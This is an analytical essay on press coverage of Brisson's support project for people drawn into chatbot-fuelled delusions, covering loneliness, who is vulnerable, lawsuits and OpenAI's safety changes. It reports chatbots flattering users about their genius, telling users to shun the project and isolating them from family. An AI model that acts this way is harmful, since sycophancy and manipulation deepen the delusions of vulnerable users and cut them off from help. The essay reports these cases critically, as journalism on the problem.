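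Brisson gave an early interview for *AI-Induced Delusions Are Driving Some Users to Psych Wards, Suicide* (Burg and Dorman, 2025), an Epoch Times article published on 9 September. He said that whenever the project tried to intervene, people went back to the chatbot, which told them to stop talking to the project. He called it "kind of impossible" to free someone from a delusion. By late November he was more hopeful, and told Harrison Dupré about successes with people who had already begun to doubt.

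That same week, in Patriquin's profile, Brisson compared chatbots to cults because they convince users of their own genius or righteousness and so cut them off from the people close to them. Speaking to Harrison Dupré, he used the comparison with an abusive relationship to describe how hard it is to admit to having been manipulated.

Patriquin writes that Brisson's view of chatbots comes almost entirely from what happened to his relative, but other users describe similar experiences. The Hustle reports that ChatGPT told Brooks the people around him didn't understand how close he was to greatness, and that some members liken getting out of a spiral to leaving a cult. Dennis Biesma, a Dutch IT worker, told AFP that he felt betrayed when his wife asked him not to talk about his chatbot at a social event, and that only the chatbot still seemed loyal.

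A chatbot can also isolate people without turning them against their families. Another man in the AFP report, a former prison officer named Millar, spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT and says he was irritating everybody around him. In Université Laval's article, Professor Marois describes a chain in which a chatbot that is always available cuts into sleep and replaces conversations with other people. If companies trained a chatbot never to disparage a user's family, that wouldn't help someone who talks to it for 16 hours a day.

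### Loneliness and therapy

When Patriquin asked what explained the project's early success, Brisson said that lonely people are prone to mental health problems and that therapy has become harder to get. People look for other relief, and a chatbot is usually the easiest to find.

This fits how many people now use chatbots. Simona Gandrabur, who leads Mila's AI Safety Studio, says that companionship or therapy is the most common use of generative AI, according to BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*. But this explanation fits the best-known spirals less well. Brooks asked about pi, Millar wanted help with letters for a compensation claim and later asked about the speed of light, and Biesma was trying to promote a novel. Adam Thomas, whom Longmore interviewed, first used ChatGPT to write an introduction for a funeral home's website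 and only later confided in it. Loneliness may explain why some people kept talking better than why they started, and having more therapists would probably not have kept Brooks from starting.

### The Mila talk, and who is vulnerable

Brisson spoke at Mila in January 2026, at an event before its AI policy conference. He described the support groups and the project's work with universities, and said that many people with "AI psychosis" had no earlier mental health concerns. "We need people to understand and break the stigma about who it affects," he said.

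The audience had a practical interest in his cases. Gandrabur's team is building safety tests for chatbots and independent "guardrails", filters that catch harmful replies. She said the team's biggest difficulty was a lack of real conversations showing how users drift towards psychosis, often over months. The project has helped other researchers obtain such chat logs, though BetaKit doesn't mention any agreement between the project and Mila.

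Some people outside the project share Brisson's view of who is at risk. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote in August 2025 that the problem was not confined to people already at risk of mental illness. Psychiatrists are more cautious. In *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, Joseph Pierre of the University of California, San Francisco, says that troubling cases are rare and more likely in people with existing problems, but can also occur in people without them. He adds that these users typically spend hours on end with a chatbot, often without sleeping or eating.

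People with no history of mental illness may also still be vulnerable to it. The psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon told People First Radio, a Canadian mental health programme, that psychosis is mostly a stress-related state in people with a genetic vulnerability, which they may not know about until they become ill. Biesma had no psychiatric history either, but doctors later diagnosed him with bipolar disorder. He doubts the diagnosis because the condition usually appears much earlier in life.

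The best clinical figure so far partly supports Brisson. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. The project's figure of over 60% with no history of mental illness is similar but measures something different, because someone in a first episode of psychosis may have had depression or anxiety for years. The patient in *You’re Not Crazy* had both, as well as ADHD. To show that chatbots are especially dangerous to first-episode patients, researchers would also need to know what share of the centre's other psychosis patients were in their first episode.

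Brisson's argument about stigma is stronger, because reducing shame doesn't depend on knowing the cause. Hudon likewise says that psychosis is not a personality flaw or a lack of intelligence. But stressing that healthy people are affected may reassure someone like Brooks while leaving people with a psychiatric history feeling that their own spirals were to be expected. Thomas, who has had behavioural problems since brain surgery at 13, needs the same help.

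### Cigarettes, cars and the courts

In his 2026 interview with The Hustle, Brisson spoke of a mass tort, referring to cars and cigarettes and to big companies that rush out products without safeguards and then blame the victims.

Cars are a better comparison than tobacco. Lawyers suing tobacco companies could draw on large studies of how smoking affects health, but no comparable studies exist for chatbots and delusions. Cars are useful to most people who drive them, and governments made them safer by requiring features like seat belts. Requiring safety changes is also closer to what Brisson is asking for. Patriquin describes the project's goal as forcing companies to change how their systems interact with people, which they could do without withdrawing the product.

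Brisson expects those changes to start in the courts, and governments to eventually require them by law. "Litigation is probably the only way to get change," he told Longmore in December 2025, explaining that he didn't think companies would regulate themselves. He told The Hustle that regulating new technologies takes decades, and that the project was trying to speed this up.

Brisson has some reason to look to the courts first. When he spoke at Mila, Canada had no law regulating AI models. A bill that would have done so died in January 2025, as did a separate bill on online harms. The minister responsible for AI had promised legislation for 2026, but it was to cover deepfakes and data privacy. At the same conference, Helen Hayes, a policy researcher at McGill University, called for an institution able to assess chatbots before the public uses them. Unlike most lawsuits, her approach would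 intervene before people were harmed.

Lawsuits can also end without a ruling. Google and Character.AI settled cases over a teenager's death the week before the talk. A settlement may compensate a family and make a company more careful, but it doesn't decide whether the chatbot was defective, so later plaintiffs still have to prove a defect.

### OpenAI's changes and Brisson's reply

OpenAI told AFP that safety was a "core priority" and that it had consulted more than 170 mental health experts. It also cited internal data showing that the rate of responses falling short of its "desired behavior" on mental health had dropped by 65% to 80%. The AFP report in the Daily Sabah attributes the drop to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, while Longmore links it to work that OpenAI announced in October.

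For every 100 responses that fell short before the change, 20 to 35 would still fall short afterwards in the same number of conversations. That is a large improvement by OpenAI's own standard, and it fits Luke Nicholls's finding that GPT-5.2 handled a simulated delusional user much better than GPT-4o did. It doesn't measure how many fewer people were harmed, since one person in a delusional spiral may receive hundreds of bad replies.

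Brisson answered that new cases were still emerging despite the changes, and that more people were now spiralling with Grok. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, because a case that is new to the project may have begun months earlier, and some users avoided the new model. Millar was spiralling when GPT-5 came out, and he found a way to go back to the older model. The Grok cases don't show whether OpenAI's changes worked, but they support Brisson's wider argument, because one company's voluntary changes don't protect people who use another company's chatbot.

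His claim that companies won't regulate themselves is too strong. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days in April 2025, months before the first lawsuit against it over this kind of harm. The later changes came after lawsuits and heavy press coverage, so it is hard to say what OpenAI would have done without them. Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, told AFP she fears that AI companies, which badly need revenue, will be tempted to make their chatbots more sycophantic again to keep people using them. Some customers would welcome that. Burg and Dorman found users mourning the loss of their AI companions when GPT-5 arrived with a more neutral manner.

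### How the main profiles present him

Most reports about the project open with somebody else.

| Report | Date | Opens with | Brisson's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison Dupré | November 2025 | A mother visiting her son | Organiser, and a source on what spiralers have in common |
| Patriquin | November 2025 | Brisson | Leader of a "human resistance" |
| NPR | January 2026 | Allan Brooks | One founder among several |
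| Daily Sabah | 2026, April or later | Millar | Organiser, and a source on new cases |
| The Hustle | 2026, April or later | Allan Brooks | Self-made entrepreneur |

Brisson is asking for safer chatbots, and Patriquin's headline makes him sound more hostile to AI than his proposals do. He did tell Patriquin that he doesn't want to live in "a world of cyborgs", and The Hustle reports that he and Brooks have largely stopped using AI. Patriquin contrasts Trois-Rivières with Silicon Valley, some 5,000 kilometres away, but also notes how much Brisson sounds like a technology founder. Brisson mixes English words like "scale" and "empower" into his French, and wants the project to get as big as possible to keep pace with AI.

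The Hustle, a business publication, mainly portrays Brisson as an entrepreneur who saw a problem, looked for a proof of concept and then built an organisation. This explains how someone without clinical training got started so quickly, but it is less helpful for judging the evidence he collected.

NPR focuses on how members help one another, so most of its story is about Brooks, James and Dex. The story describes the support group fairly but leaves out part of the project's work. NPR says that Brisson is "interested in expanding the group's work into advocacy", but by then the project had already spoken to lawmakers and referred Brooks to the lawyers who filed his suit.

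Other broadcasters have also preferred to feature people who went through a spiral themselves. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, from June 2026, begins with Micky Small going to the beach for a date with someone who never came. A CNN story on the website of the California station KION describes Brooks as co-leading the group. Brisson hasn't been through a spiral himself, which may be why reporters tend to ask him about numbers and trends.

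### What reporters checked

Reporters have checked individual stories more thoroughly than the project's totals. Patriquin saw screenshots of the relative's conversation with ChatGPT and interviewed Brisson, Jain and Brooks. AFP saw transcripts of Biesma's chats and the nearly 400-page book Millar wrote about his theory. CNN joined the group's Discord server but said it had not independently confirmed members' stories.

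None of these reports describes anyone checking how many cases the project has, or how many involved a death or hospitalisation. Harrison Dupré attributes the total of nearly 250 to Brisson, while Patriquin states a similar figure as fact. NPR warns that it can't verify OpenAI's estimate of users with possible signs of mania or psychosis, but gives no such warning about Brisson's count of six deaths or hospitalisations among his first ten replies. A reporter could have asked to see those ten questionnaires with the names removed.

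The coverage contains at least one checkable mistake. Burg and Dorman write that Brisson said his relative was probably using the sycophantic version of ChatGPT that OpenAI later withdrew, but the relative was home from hospital before that version came out. They also write, in their own words, that "only regular use of ChatGPT" had brought the relative to the brink of insanity, which a family's account can't establish.

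NPR says that the project's moderators also invited reporters to contact members who wanted to tell their stories. This spares other members unwanted attention, but it means reporters mostly hear from people who value the group and are willing to talk, and have a much harder time reaching anyone who found it unhelpful or left after an argument.

Perhaps partly for this reason, there seems to be no critical reporting on Brisson or the project. Marois stresses that AI-induced psychosis is rare and says it has attracted press coverage because it is sensational, but this is a criticism of the coverage, not of the project. A more sceptical reporter might ask how the project trains its moderators, or how it keeps its referrals to lawyers separate from its support for people in distress. The Daily Tribune (2026), a Philippine newspaper, mentions the project immediately after noting that no established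 treatment exists, so readers could easily mistake the group for a substitute for treatment, which its moderators say it isn't.

### French-language coverage and the documentary

The main profiles are all in English, although Patriquin found Brisson most self-assured in French. No French-language profile has surfaced, and Université Laval's French-language article is about chatbots and mental health in general. Quebec's French-language press may have covered him, however. An interview in French would be useful because he could explain his views in more detail.

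Patriquin also reported that Brisson would appear in a forthcoming documentary by Carole Cadwalladr, the British journalist who investigated Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. It is unclear whether the film has been finished. The most recent profile of Brisson appears to be The Hustle's, published between April and July 2026, although NPR updated the web version of its January report in August.
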